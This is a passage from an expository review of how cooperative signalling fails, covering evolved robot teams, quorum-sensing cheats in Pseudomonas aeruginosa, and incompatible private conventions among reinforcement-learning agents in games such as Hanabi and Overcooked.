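In the run with a compass, Montes-Gonzalez added two inputs for the direction and nearness of the food, and both robots drove almost straight to it in every episode. Their fitness was 0.928 with or without the signal. Signalling had fallen below 1.5 per cent by generation 65 and stopped by generation 90.

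The compass made the signal redundant, so selection stopped maintaining it. That does not fully explain why signalling fell to zero. Sending a signal was not penalised, so its frequency could have drifted up or down. Unneeded signals may have disturbed the partner's steering, since each one changes four of the network's inputs. In a population of only 48, controllers that did not signal may also have taken over by chance. A single run with a compass cannot distinguish between these explanations.

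A signal can also fail to help because something prevents the receiver from acting on it. In another version, Montes-Gonzalez added hand-designed reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles, which could override the evolved network. The robots signalled 97.1 per cent of the time they were on the food and 16.4 per cent of the time they were not. They also responded to the signal, since random directions lowered their score from 0.257 to 0.195. But with the signal blocked they scored 0.268, no worse than with it.

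The first two links of the chain seem to have worked in this team, but the reflexes disrupted the third link. The reflexes controlled the robots for about a third of the time, which interrupted searches and approaches, and a nearby partner triggered the avoidance reflex just as an obstacle would. The two robots were on the food together only 4.9 per cent of the time.

When Montes-Gonzalez also let the reflexes' priorities evolve, obstacles came to influence the avoidance reflex less in all three runs. One of the three teams benefited from its signal, scoring 0.362 with it and 0.300 without it.

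### Calls that also guide the caller

Ablation can also show that one channel serves two functions. It did so in Nunley's predator simulation for agents that needed to hear their own calls. More than 2,000 evolutionary runs produced 112 pairs with perfect scores, most of which used one of three strategies. Safety callers called after reaching safe cover. Alarm indicators called throughout a threat but could escape without hearing themselves. Self-regulatory callers also called during a threat, but they needed to hear their own calls.

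| Strategy | Pairs | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear its partner | Can hear neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 25 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

All three groups lost the same amount when they could not hear their partners, so the calls were equally important as signals between agents. But the groups differed in how much they used their own calls. A safety caller has already reached cover when it calls, so it has little need to hear itself. A self-regulatory caller's own call feeds back into its network and keeps the escape going. These agents lost more when they could not hear themselves than when they could not hear their partners.

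In these agents, one mutation could damage both functions. Each controller has a single input for calls, which adds the agent's own call to its partner's. A mutation in a weight from that input changes the response to both calls, and a mutation that silences the agent removes both functions. Nunley's ablations can separate the two functions because the ablations act on the sound before it reaches the network.

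However, this separation fails when both agents are calling, because removing either call reduces the network's input from 2 to 1. The difference between the two ablations must therefore begin when only one agent is calling.

Nunley identified the self-regulatory callers in a separate test, by checking whether a single agent's behaviour changed when it could not hear itself. Their large loss in the full task is therefore partly expected, but it confirms that depending on their own calls matters when two agents have to survive together. Each network had only five neurons, and Nunley suggests that the calls may have served as an external memory. Larger networks might have less need for one.

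### The same controllers under different physics

Cooperative signalling can also fail when the controllers stay the same. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes two robots, A and B, that evolved together in a flat, simplified simulation and had different controllers. They were then moved, without retraining, into a three-dimensional simulation with friction and inertia. In 30 trials from different starting positions, A reached the food once and B never did.

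To test whether B lacked information, Montes-Gonzalez changed one of its inputs. When A was signalling and B was still far from the food, the input that normally gave the food's direction gave A's direction instead. B came closer to the food in seven of the 30 trials but still never reached it. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the signal was probably not the main problem, and that B could not navigate well enough under the new physics to use it, which places the failure in the action link of the chain.

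The success counts depend heavily on the definition of reaching the food, which required a robot to come within 8 cm of it. The study also reports a score for each robot's closest approach, which can be converted back into a distance. In seven of the trials that counted as failures, A came within 9 cm. B never came closer than about 20 cm with its normal input, but it came within 9 cm twice when it received A's direction. The extra information therefore helped B more than its lack of successes suggests. The study reports no score for the same pair in the original simulation, so the results do not show how much the move reduced performance.

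*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* describes a pair that evolved for a further 150 generations in the three-dimensional simulation. These robots reached the food far more often, but the signal made no detectable difference to their success. Across 500 episodes, robot A succeeded in 49.8 per cent with the signal and 49.0 per cent without it, and robot B in 71.2 per cent with it and 73.4 per cent without. If each condition had 500 independent episodes, the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points. Tripling the length of the episodes had a much larger effect, raising A's success rate from 15.7 to 52.7 per cent and B's from 21.0 to 72.7 per cent.

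The signal seemed to help robots that had got stuck. In the longest episodes, stuck robots got free in 12.2 per cent of cases when they were receiving a signal and in 1.5 per cent when they were not. In the study's interpretation, the signal helped stuck robots locally but had no general role in guiding robots to the food.

In this comparison, a robot received a signal only after its partner had reached the food, so the cases with and without a signal came from different situations. For example, a partner at the food may have left the stuck robot more room elsewhere in the arena. Each long stall also contributed many cases, so a few robots that were badly stuck while their partners were still searching could lower the rate for cases without a signal. Switching the signal on or off at random whenever a robot stalled would show whether the signal caused the difference.

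Fixed rules, rather than the evolved networks, produced much of the signalling. Once a robot had reached the food, one rule made it signal at 90 per cent of its decisions. Another made a stuck robot choose the signalling action at least 20 per cent of the time, rising to as much as 95 per cent in a long stall. The fitness score also rewarded signalling at the food and approaching a partner that signalled there. The results therefore show the effects of a partly imposed signal but give little evidence about whether selection would have maintained it.

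In both studies, the robots also received the direction of the food as an input. In the later compass experiments, similar information ended signalling when no rule or reward supported it. Montes-Gonzalez suggests this may be why communication in the earlier work needed extra support.

### Partners that follow a mutant

A mutant that changes its behaviour usually fails because its partner behaves as before. But the partner's behaviour can change too if it responds to what the mutant does. *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* (Bernard, Bredèche and André, 2020) studied this with simulated robots that hunted in pairs. A robot earned 125 points for catching a "boar" and 250 for a "stag", but only if its partner joined it at the same prey. The robots had no separate signal, but each could see where the other was.

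The researchers first evolved 30 populations that hunted only boars, by giving no reward for stags. They then restored the reward and continued for 6,000 generations. None of the 30 populations switched to stags when the arena held one boar and one stag, but 12 did when it held nine of each.

In the fuller arena, the robots had to agree on one particular animal. In the populations that switched to stags, partners had evolved to circle each other as they moved, which kept them together, so a mutant that headed for a stag could bring its partner along. In a third version, mutation could duplicate a robot's whole network, and the two partners then used different copies. All 30 populations evolved pairs with a leader and a follower, and 22 switched to stags.

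Following removes the barrier because a robot that chooses a stag earns nothing if its partner goes to a boar. Suppose a mutant chooses a stag with probability 0.1 and a boar otherwise. If its partner always goes to the boar, the mutant earns an average of 112.5 points per hunt (0.9 × 125), while an ordinary boar hunter earns 125. A clonal pair of such mutants choosing independently does even worse. They agree on a stag 1 per cent of the time and on a boar 81 per cent of the time, and earn 103.75 on average. Such a pair would overtake the boar hunters only if each robot chose stags more than two thirds of the time.

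If the partner follows the mutant to whichever prey it chooses, the hunt never fails. The mutant then earns 0.1 × 250 + 0.9 × 125, or 137.5 points, each time it leads. Even a slight preference for stags is an advantage, and selection can increase it gradually. Biologists call this an indirect genetic effect, because a gene in one individual changes the behaviour of another.

The first two versions also differ in the number of prey. With 18 prey in the arena, pairs probably spent less time finding either kind, which may itself have made switching easier. Preventing the robots from seeing each other in the fuller arena would help show how much of the effect came from following.

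Following helps here because a robot's movement shows which prey it has chosen. It would not remove the barrier between a code in which a light means food and one in which it means poison, because the light itself does not show which it means. Following could also make some faults worse, since a mutation that sends a leader to the wrong place also wastes the time of a follower that might have found the food by searching independently.

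### Changing many controllers, or the whole partner

Few studies have made random mutations in a coordinating pair and counted their effects. Bernard and colleagues came close by producing 100,000 mutants of one boar-hunting controller and testing how often each hunted stags. Each of the controller's 410 weights had a 0.005 probability of changing, so mutants averaged about two changes and about 13 per cent had none. Only 192 mutants hunted stags more than 1 per cent of the time, and none hunted only stags.

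Useful changes were therefore rare, but they did occur. Each population produced ten new mutants per generation, or 60,000 in the main part of the experiment. If the same rate applied throughout, more than 100 of them would have had some tendency to hunt stags. Such mutants never took over in the arena with two prey, which suggests that selection against partial switches was a large part of the barrier.

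The count covers only changes in the choice of prey. It does not show how many of the 100,000 mutants hunted badly or could no longer stay with a partner.

Another approach replaces one partner with an agent that has a different controller. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, did this with agents that had no dedicated signal. Two agents move around a ring and sense only whether something is nearby. They have to find each other without being held up by a fixed object or by a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements. An agent can recognise its partner only by how the two respond to each other.

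The agents had evolved with clones of themselves. Merritt and colleagues then paired successful controllers from separate evolutionary runs, a far larger change than any single mutation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, networks with three neurons averaged 0.779 and networks with four averaged 0.841. Most pairs either worked well or failed almost completely.

The similarity of two controllers' weights was a poor guide to whether they would work together. The distance between their weights accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in performance among the three-neuron networks, and only 7 per cent among the four-neuron ones. Some pairs with very different weights coordinated well, while others with more similar weights failed. Knowing how many weights a mutation changes, or by how much, may therefore do little to predict whether a pair will still work.

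Success could even depend on which side of the ring each agent was on. One pair scored 1 in one arrangement and 0.673 after swapping sides. Working with a stranger may also require less mutual recognition than it seems to. When Merritt and colleagues tested one of the agents with a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate and could not sense the agent, the agent often treated the decoy as a partner.

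## Bacteria with a broken signal gene or receptor gene

Researchers know which gene in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* produces the signal and which produces its receptor, whereas in most of the robot studies they had to infer which link a mutation would break. They can disable either gene, or wait for mutations to arise, and compare how the mutants grow alone and among normal cells. Popat and colleagues studied this species, which infects burns and the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis.

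*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells coordinate by quorum sensing. They release a signal molecule, made by an enzyme that the gene *lasI* encodes, and the molecule builds up as the population grows. Above a threshold concentration, it binds to a receptor protein, LasR, which then switches on dozens of other genes. Some of these genes encode proteases, enzymes that leave the cell and digest protein outside it. The fragments can feed any cell nearby, including one that made no enzyme. According to *Microbial Primer*, one of these enzymes brings a greater benefit when cells are densely packed, so it makes sense for production to depend on density.

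Each cell normally sends and receives signals, and it uses energy to make the signal and the enzymes. A signal-negative mutant has a broken *lasI* gene, so it makes no signal but can still respond to its neighbours' signals. A signal-blind mutant has a broken *lasR* gene, so it does not respond to signals and makes very little protease. Either mutation can disable more than one link because *lasI* and *lasR* are at the top of a hierarchy of quorum-sensing circuits. *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* explains that losing either gene shuts down all three circuits in the standard laboratory strain.

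### Failing alone and prospering in company

Diggle, Griffin, Campbell and West (2007) tested both mutants in *Cooperation and conflict in quorum-sensing bacterial populations*. According to National Geographic's *Cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers*, they grew the bacteria in a liquid whose only food was protein, so a population needed proteases to grow well. Normal cells grew well, but both mutants grew poorly by themselves. Adding signal molecules improved the growth of the signal-negative mutant. The signal-blind mutant matched normal cells only when the researchers added proteases.

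The researchers then mixed each mutant with normal cells in the same liquid.

| | Signal-negative | Signal-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alone on protein | Poor | Poor |
| What improved it | Added signal | Added proteases |
| Share of the mixture at the start | 3% | 1% |
| Share after two days | 66% | 45% |

The ratio of signal-blind to normal cells rose 81-fold, from 1:99 to 45:55. The ratio of signal-negative to normal cells rose 63-fold. Because bacteria reproduce by dividing in two, each increase amounts to about six more doublings for the mutants than for the normal cells over two days.

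The mutants therefore grow poorly in a pure culture but multiply fastest in a mixed one, where normal cells supply the missing signal or enzymes and the mutants save the energy of making them. Biologists call such a mutant a cheat, without implying intent. In the Lewis game, an agent saves nothing by staying silent. Unlike the robots that stopped lighting up at crowded food, these bacteria gain whether or not their neighbours do worse.

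### Receptor mutants that arise in culture

Diggle and colleagues added the mutants themselves, whereas Sandoz, Mitzimberg and Schuster (2007), in *Social cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, started with normal cells and moved the culture to fresh protein medium every day. After 12 days they isolated colonies that released very little protease, and all had mutations in the receptor gene. By day 20, such mutants made up 40 per cent of the cultures. The usual range for this kind of experiment is 25 to 40 per cent, according to *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*.

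The mutants do not take over completely, partly because their advantage shrinks as they become common. *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that receptor mutants starting at 1 per cent of the population reached 24 per cent in 24 hours, while those starting at 10 per cent reached only 17 per cent in 12 hours. The ratio of mutants to normal cells rose 31-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second. The longer duration explains only part of this difference. When mutants are common, there are fewer proteases and all the cells grow more slowly, so saving energy gives a mutant a smaller advantage.

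Cheats can still harm the population when their advantage is smaller. According to National Geographic, Sandoz and colleagues found that overall growth fell when there were too many cheats. However, this decline is often missing in cultures that begin with only normal cells, possibly because of other mutations. *Evolution of the Quorum Sensing Regulon in Cooperating Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes a mutation in the gene *psdR* that spreads within days and probably helps cells absorb digested protein. A population that uses its food better can tolerate more cells that don't help to produce it.

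Sandoz and colleagues also found cheats in which further mutations had restored protease production. *Bacteria join ranks of lazy cheaters* (2007) presents this as a mechanism that rescues the group from starvation. But a benefit shared by the whole culture cannot by itself explain why restored cells would outgrow the cheats around them. Either the restored cells also benefit individually, such as by getting first access to the protein they digest, or they arose often enough to appear without any advantage.

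Later sequencing showed in more detail which kinds of bacteria were in these cultures. *Cooperation and Cheating through a Secreted Aminopeptidase* examined 30 isolates, nine of them from the 2007 experiment, and sorted them by two abilities that depend on quorum sensing: digesting milk protein and growing on adenosine, a small molecule that cells break down internally. Some isolates could do both, some could do neither, and a third group could digest the protein but not grow on adenosine. That combination would be expected of a receptor mutant that had regained its proteases by another route.

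### When responding pays the cell itself

Suppose that in a well-stirred culture, normal cells and signal-blind mutants get the same growth *G* from the shared digested protein. Making signals and enzymes reduces a normal cell's growth by *c*, while other genes that LasR switches on increase its own growth by *p*. A normal cell's growth is therefore *G* + *p* − *c* and a mutant's is *G*, so the mutant grows faster whenever *c* is greater than *p*. The shared benefit *G* cancels out, however large it is, so the population's need for proteases does not stop the mutant from spreading.

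Adenosine makes *p* large. Cells digest it with an enzyme that stays inside them, and they need a working LasR to make that enzyme. *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* (Mund, Diggle and Harrison, 2017) used this to separate the two links. The researchers disabled either *lasI* or *lasR* by inserting another gene into it, then grew the mutants on different mixtures of adenosine and amino acids. Any cell can use the amino acids. When adenosine was the only food, pure cultures of the signal-negative (*lasI*) mutant reached about 7 per cent of the density of normal cultures.

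Added signal restored the signal-negative mutant's growth and even let it overtake normal cells, which fits other evidence that making the signal burdens the cell. The mutant also outgrew normal cells when the two started in equal numbers. The signal-blind mutant gained nothing from added signal or normal neighbours, because neither could supply the enzyme it needed, which works inside the cell. A signal-negative mutant can therefore cheat even when the benefit of responding stays inside the cell, since it uses its neighbours' signal to make its own enzyme. A signal-blind mutant cannot respond to the signal, so it can cheat only when its neighbours produce a benefit it can share.

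It is less clear how well a private benefit protects quorum sensing when cells also need shared proteases. An earlier experiment had found that adding adenosine to a protein medium kept receptor mutants from evolving. *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods* reports new mixed cultures that began with about 1 per cent receptor mutants and grew on protein, adenosine or both. The results raised the question of how adenosine had suppressed the mutants in the original experiment. The proposed explanation is that repeated transfers had selected for mutations that greatly improved growth on adenosine. If such a mutation arises in a cell with a working receptor, the cell's descendants can displace receptor mutants simply because they use the food better. *Evolution of the Quorum Sensing Regulon* describes one such mutation, which gives cells extra copies of a stretch of DNA containing the gene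 for the adenosine-digesting enzyme. LasR controls that gene, so the extra copies should most benefit cells whose receptor still works.

Another private benefit is protection from cyanide. LasR activates both cyanide production and a gene that protects the cell against it. According to *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, receptor mutants are sensitive to cyanide, and otherwise normal cells that cannot make cyanide fail to keep these mutants in check. A cheat with a broken receptor avoids the burden of responding to the signal but loses protection against its neighbours' cyanide.

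### Groups of relatives and slow-moving signals

A mutant can exploit only the cells it grows beside. Diggle and colleagues found that mutants were much less likely to become established when the bacteria in a culture were closely related. Suppose that half the cells in a population are mutants and every cell founds a separate culture. If the mutant cultures grow to 7 per cent of the normal density, the figure Mund and colleagues measured for signal-negative cells on adenosine, mutants make up only 6.5 per cent of all cells when the cultures are pooled (0.07/1.07). After a second round, they make up about 0.5 per cent. In one mixed flask, the mutants would have increased instead. Separate cultures favour signalling, as Hamilton's rule predicts, because the benefits go to cells that carry the intact gene.

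In *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria* (2012), Rumbaugh, Trivedi and colleagues found the same effect of relatedness in living mice, using normal cells and a mutant that cannot detect the signal.

In those experiments, selection could act on only two strains, but Popat and colleagues let mutations accumulate. At low relatedness, mutants with weaker signalling and weaker responses invaded the populations. Their mutations were diverse, and only some were in genes already known to regulate quorum sensing. The evolved populations were also less harmful to wax moths. In a separate treatment, the researchers added artificial signal, so the signal concentration no longer indicated how many cells were present. Selection then reduced signalling. Misleading information can therefore undermine a signalling system even when cheats have not invaded it.

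Slow diffusion can have a similar effect to relatedness, because it keeps signals and food near the cells that produced them. When Mund and colleagues solidified the medium with agar, the signal spread more slowly, and signal-negative mutants did worse in mixed cultures than in liquid mixed cultures. In pure cultures, the mutants' relative growth fell as they had to rely more on adenosine, and agar did not change how strongly it fell. The researchers suggest that the thick mucus in the lungs of cystic fibrosis patients may partly protect signalling cells in the same way.

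Living in a fixed place is not enough to stop cheats. Popat, Crusz and colleagues (2012), in *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, found that cheats also exploit normal cells in biofilms, the dense, slimy layers that bacteria form on surfaces. Cheats made the biofilms thinner and easier to kill with antibiotics, and they reduced population growth more than they did among free-floating cells. Mutants can still reach their neighbours' enzymes when both types live close together in a biofilm.

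There is also evidence of kin selection in natural populations. *Microbial Primer* reports that genes for the shared products of quorum sensing vary more than genes for its private products. This is expected if other cells get some of the benefit, because selection then removes harmful mutations less efficiently.

### Cheats or adaptations in infected lungs

Receptor mutants are common in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, even though the bacteria use quorum sensing to infect their hosts. *Bacteria join ranks of lazy cheaters* accounts for this by treating the mutants as cheats that exploit normal cells, which will be present if infection requires quorum sensing. The mouse experiments show that mutants can exploit normal cells in an animal, but not that this explains the mutants in patients.

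Mutants may also spread without exploiting normal cells. In Diggle and colleagues' 2007 experiments, both mutants vastly outgrew normal cells in a rich medium, where cells didn't need proteases, because they saved the resources that normal cells used to make unneeded products. *The end of the reign of a “master regulator”?* points out that receptor mutants also arise in other conditions that involve no shared products, and concludes that cheating cannot be the only cause.

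Several studies identify possible direct advantages for receptor mutants in the lung. *Nutrient Availability as a Mechanism for Selection of Antibiotic Tolerant Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found that the mutants use less oxygen and more nitrate, which should suit the oxygen-poor, nitrate-rich airways of cystic fibrosis patients. They also resisted two antibiotics that doctors often prescribe for the disease, although the mutants could arise without exposure to antibiotics. *Evolution of biofilm-adapted gene expression profiles in lasR-deficient clinical Pseudomonas aeruginosa isolates* found that mutant strains from patients had the gene activity typical of a biofilm even without the conditions that normally trigger it.

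*Metabolic basis for the evolution of a common pathogenic Pseudomonas aeruginosa variant* makes the strongest case that receptor mutants can spread without cheating. Its model uses the growth of normal cells and receptor mutants when each is grown alone, and differences in their metabolism were enough to account for the mutants' rise. In laboratory and clinical strains, that rise also depended on a regulatory system that helps determine which nutrients a cell uses first. These findings do not rule out that the mutants also benefit from their neighbours' enzymes when protein is the main food.

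The host's defences can limit the spread of receptor mutants. In *Inflammation-like environments limit the loss of quorum sensing in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, these mutants spread quickly in cultures without oxidative stress, the chemical damage that accompanies inflammation. A combination of this stress and free amino acids limited their spread, because losing the receptor makes cells more sensitive to hydrogen peroxide. Under stress, receptor mutations took hold only in cells that already had another mutation that kept their tolerance high.

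Any explanation also has to account for which receptor the bacteria lose. Chen, Déziel and colleagues (2019) note in *Social cheating in a Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum-sensing variant* that LasR mutants are common in the lungs of cystic fibrosis patients, whereas mutants lacking RhlR, the receptor of a second quorum-sensing circuit, are not.

Mutants can cheat only if there are cooperators to exploit, so the composition of a population can show whether its mutants are still cheating. *Evolution of lasR mutants in polymorphic Pseudomonas aeruginosa populations facilitates chronic infection* describes a patient who carried several kinds of bacteria, including receptor mutants that had appeared during the infection, so exploitation was possible. *Within-host population structure, migration, and parallel adaptive evolution of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found the same disabling *lasR* mutation in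 all 450 lung isolates from another patient. If no cells with an intact receptor remained, these mutants had no others of their species to supply LasR-controlled products. They may have spread as cheats at first, or the strain may have carried the mutation when it infected the patient. Either way, the population survived without a receptor that laboratory cultures need to grow on protein.

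## Agents trained by reinforcement learning: new partners, lost messages and silence

A bacterium that loses its receptor gene cannot learn to respond without it. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its controller through experience to earn more reward, so while it is still learning it can often adapt to a faulty partner. But developers usually train a team together and then freeze its controllers. So the harm from a small change depends on whether it happens during or after training, and on whether the agents can train again.

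### How training produces a private code

Mutation changes a controller at random, and selection then keeps or removes the result. Many reinforcement learning methods instead estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the reward, then shift all the parameters in the direction that increases it. Whether a change improves one agent depends on what its partner currently does, so the sender and the receiver shape each other's behaviour.

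In the two-state signalling game, a pair's probability of success is ½ + 2(*s* − ½)(*t* − ½), where *s* and *t* are how often the sender and the receiver follow a particular code. The slope is 2(*t* − ½) for the sender and 2(*s* − ½) for the receiver, so training pushes each agent towards the code its partner favours, even if the preference is slight. If both learn at the same speed, they settle on that particular code when *s* + *t* starts above 1, and on the opposite code when it starts below 1. With the sender starting at 0.52, lowering the receiver's starting value from 0.49 to 0.47 is enough to change which code the pair learns.

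These starting values depend on the random numbers used to set up a training run, which researchers control with a "seed". Two runs of the same program with different seeds can produce codes that work equally well but contradict each other. Such a code is private, because only agents from the same run can interpret it.

Researchers often study private codes in Hanabi, a card game in which players share one score. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. The partner understands this signal, but any other player would take the hint literally and be misled.

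Continued training can repair a code through the same process that created it. Suppose a fault lowers *s* from 1 to 0.3 while the receiver still follows the code perfectly. Success drops to 0.3, but the slope for the sender is +1, so training pushes the sender back towards the code. If the controllers are frozen, success stays at 0.3. In an evolving population of clonal teams, selection would probably remove this team and copy a working one.

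Learning can recover from a complete reversal of the sender's code, which reduces success to 0. Both agents then move towards ½, and success rises to 0.5. From there, small random differences push the pair towards one code or the other. Unlike the robot colonies with a working code, this pair starts at the bottom of the fitness valley, so every step can improve its score.

### Two perfect teams that fail together

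Self-play tests agents with the partners they were trained with, and cross-play tests them with partners from a separate training run. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to show how much the two results can differ. An agent called Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can send her partner Bob "on" or "off" without penalty, show him the pet for a penalty of 3, or take a reward of 1 without helping him. Bob then either guesses which animal it is or takes a reward of 1. A correct guess earns the team 10, and a wrong one loses it 10.

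Suppose one team learns that "on" means cat and another learns that it means dog. Both teams score 10 in self-play. When Alice from one team meets Bob from the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and they score −10. Neither controller has changed. Alice still signals, and Bob still perceives the signal and acts on it, but he follows the opposite code. A mutation that reverses the receiver's response has the same result.

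If Bob shares Alice's code with probability *c*, signalling scores 20*c* − 10 on average, whereas showing him the pet always scores 7, so signalling is better only when *c* is greater than 0.85. With a partner from a separate run, *c* is ½ and signalling scores 0 on average. An agent that expects to meet strangers should therefore show the pet, even though this scores less than either private code in self-play.

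### Other-Play and the symmetry argument

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training agents to work with new partners without any practice together, which is called zero-shot coordination. The method relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game's states and actions that leave the game unchanged. In the pet game, one symmetry swaps "cat" with "dog" and another swaps "on" with "off", because nothing in the rules links a signal to an animal.

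Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of controllers *π*¹ and *π*² with the highest expected reward, *J*(*π*¹, *π*²). Other-Play instead maximises

*E*[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))],

where *φ* is a symmetry chosen at random and *E* is the average over all these choices. Each agent has to do well with a partner that might have attached the labels differently. In the pet game, either private code scores 10 under half the relabellings and −10 under the other half, for an average of 0. Showing the pet scores 7 under all of them, so Other-Play prefers it.

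Hu and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this caution with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 if they both choose the same one of nine identical levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play teams settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but agents from separate self-play runs match only about one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average. Other-Play teams choose the tenth lever, which earns them 0.9 instead of 1 in self-play, but also 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

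Swapping the colours in Hanabi does not change the game, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours separately for each agent in every training game. A hint that one agent gave as "blue" might reach its partner as "red", which prevented the agents from relying on a rule that links blue to the leftmost card. The researchers tested 12 agents for each method, with three seeds for each of four network designs.

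| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with the standard method lost nearly 90 per cent of their score when they played with partners from other training runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to ask its partner to discard the first card, but the partner responded by playing the second card. Training with Other-Play prevented most such failures and barely changed the self-play scores.

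The extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, helped slightly more than Other-Play did on its own. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to rely on what a hint literally reveals. Shuffling the colours left some private codes intact. The worst partner in the Other-Play group used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", and this rule works however the colours are shuffled.

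Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. An agent that coordinates well with closely related agents may therefore still coordinate poorly with people.

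Other-Play also needs to know a game's symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues obtained competitive scores by training all the agents at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover useful relabellings for themselves, and using these in Other-Play improves their cross-play.

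### Making agents less certain while they learn

Forkel and colleagues found that a standard training method can produce compatible agents without being given the symmetries. The method already gives agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, known as an entropy bonus, and the researchers made this bonus much larger. After training, each agent always takes the action it had been most likely to choose.

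In the two-state game without the bonus, a slight preference for one code grows until the pair adopts it. The bonus pulls both *s* and *t* back towards ½. If success is worth 1 and the weight on the bonus is *α*, a small shared preference grows at a rate of 2 − 4*α*. When *α* is greater than ½, the preference shrinks, and every run ends in the same place whatever its seed. Forkel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised learner that has a separate parameter for every choice and follows the exact slope.

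The table gives their Hanabi scores for the same network design with a low and a high bonus.

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, raising the bonus increased the cross-play score by nine points and lowered the self-play score by 0.03. The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30, from methods designed specifically for unfamiliar partners. With four players, the higher bonus turned almost total failure into near-perfect play. Each result comes from only four or five training runs, but these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

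The method can also destroy communication. In the two-state game, signals are the only way to coordinate, so a bonus large enough to prevent private codes leaves both agents guessing. The pet game offers a safe alternative, showing the pet, but this stops working if the penalty for it is 8 instead of 3. Showing the pet would still earn 2, more than the reward of 1 that Alice can take for herself. But Bob's choices are so random during training that Alice cannot rely on him to guess correctly after she shows it, so she learns to take the 1. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn.

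In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether small differences in the training program also make agents incompatible. They used Other-Play to train 176 pairs of agents on Yokai, with 22 versions of the program and eight seeds for each. The versions differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule, the number of network layers and how the networks were initialised. These changes affect how a controller learns, so they alter its behaviour less directly than a mutation does.

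Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from different seeds of the same version, so changing the program caused no measurable loss beyond that caused by changing the seed. This is evidence against the idea that any small difference between learned controllers breaks their coordination, although it covers only one game and one method. Wolski and colleagues also discarded the 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play, so the comparison shows only that versions whose agents played well with their own partners were compatible with each other.

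### Partners that adapt in return

Unlike people, the partners that agents usually train with don't adapt to them. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most studies of teamwork with strangers use partners that follow simple rules or have frozen controllers. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents with partners that adapt. They used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two agents had to prepare one of three recipes together. The agents had no message channel, so each could judge the other's plan only from its actions.

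Agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75 per cent of the time with unfamiliar ones. Some failures came from disagreement about the recipe, but agents that had settled on the same recipe in separate runs also often failed together, which suggests that they relied on different private cues or signals while preparing it.

Biswas and colleagues tried to prevent private codes by never letting two partners learn at the same time. They first trained a set of adaptive agents with simple hand-designed partners that each followed one fixed recipe. They then froze the adaptive agents and trained the final agent with them. A frozen partner cannot help invent a new code, and an agent that must work with several partners gains little from a code that only one of them understands. When agents met unfamiliar partners, success fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with this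 nested training, compared with 81.25 points for agents that had learned together in pairs.

The results also show the limits of training with varied but fixed partners. Five existing methods achieved about 95 per cent success with partners that did not adapt, but only 35 to 56 per cent with partners that did. Nested training raised the success rate with adaptive partners to between 68 and 92 per cent. The test partners came from new seeds but had been trained in the same way as the training partners, so they were not entirely unfamiliar.

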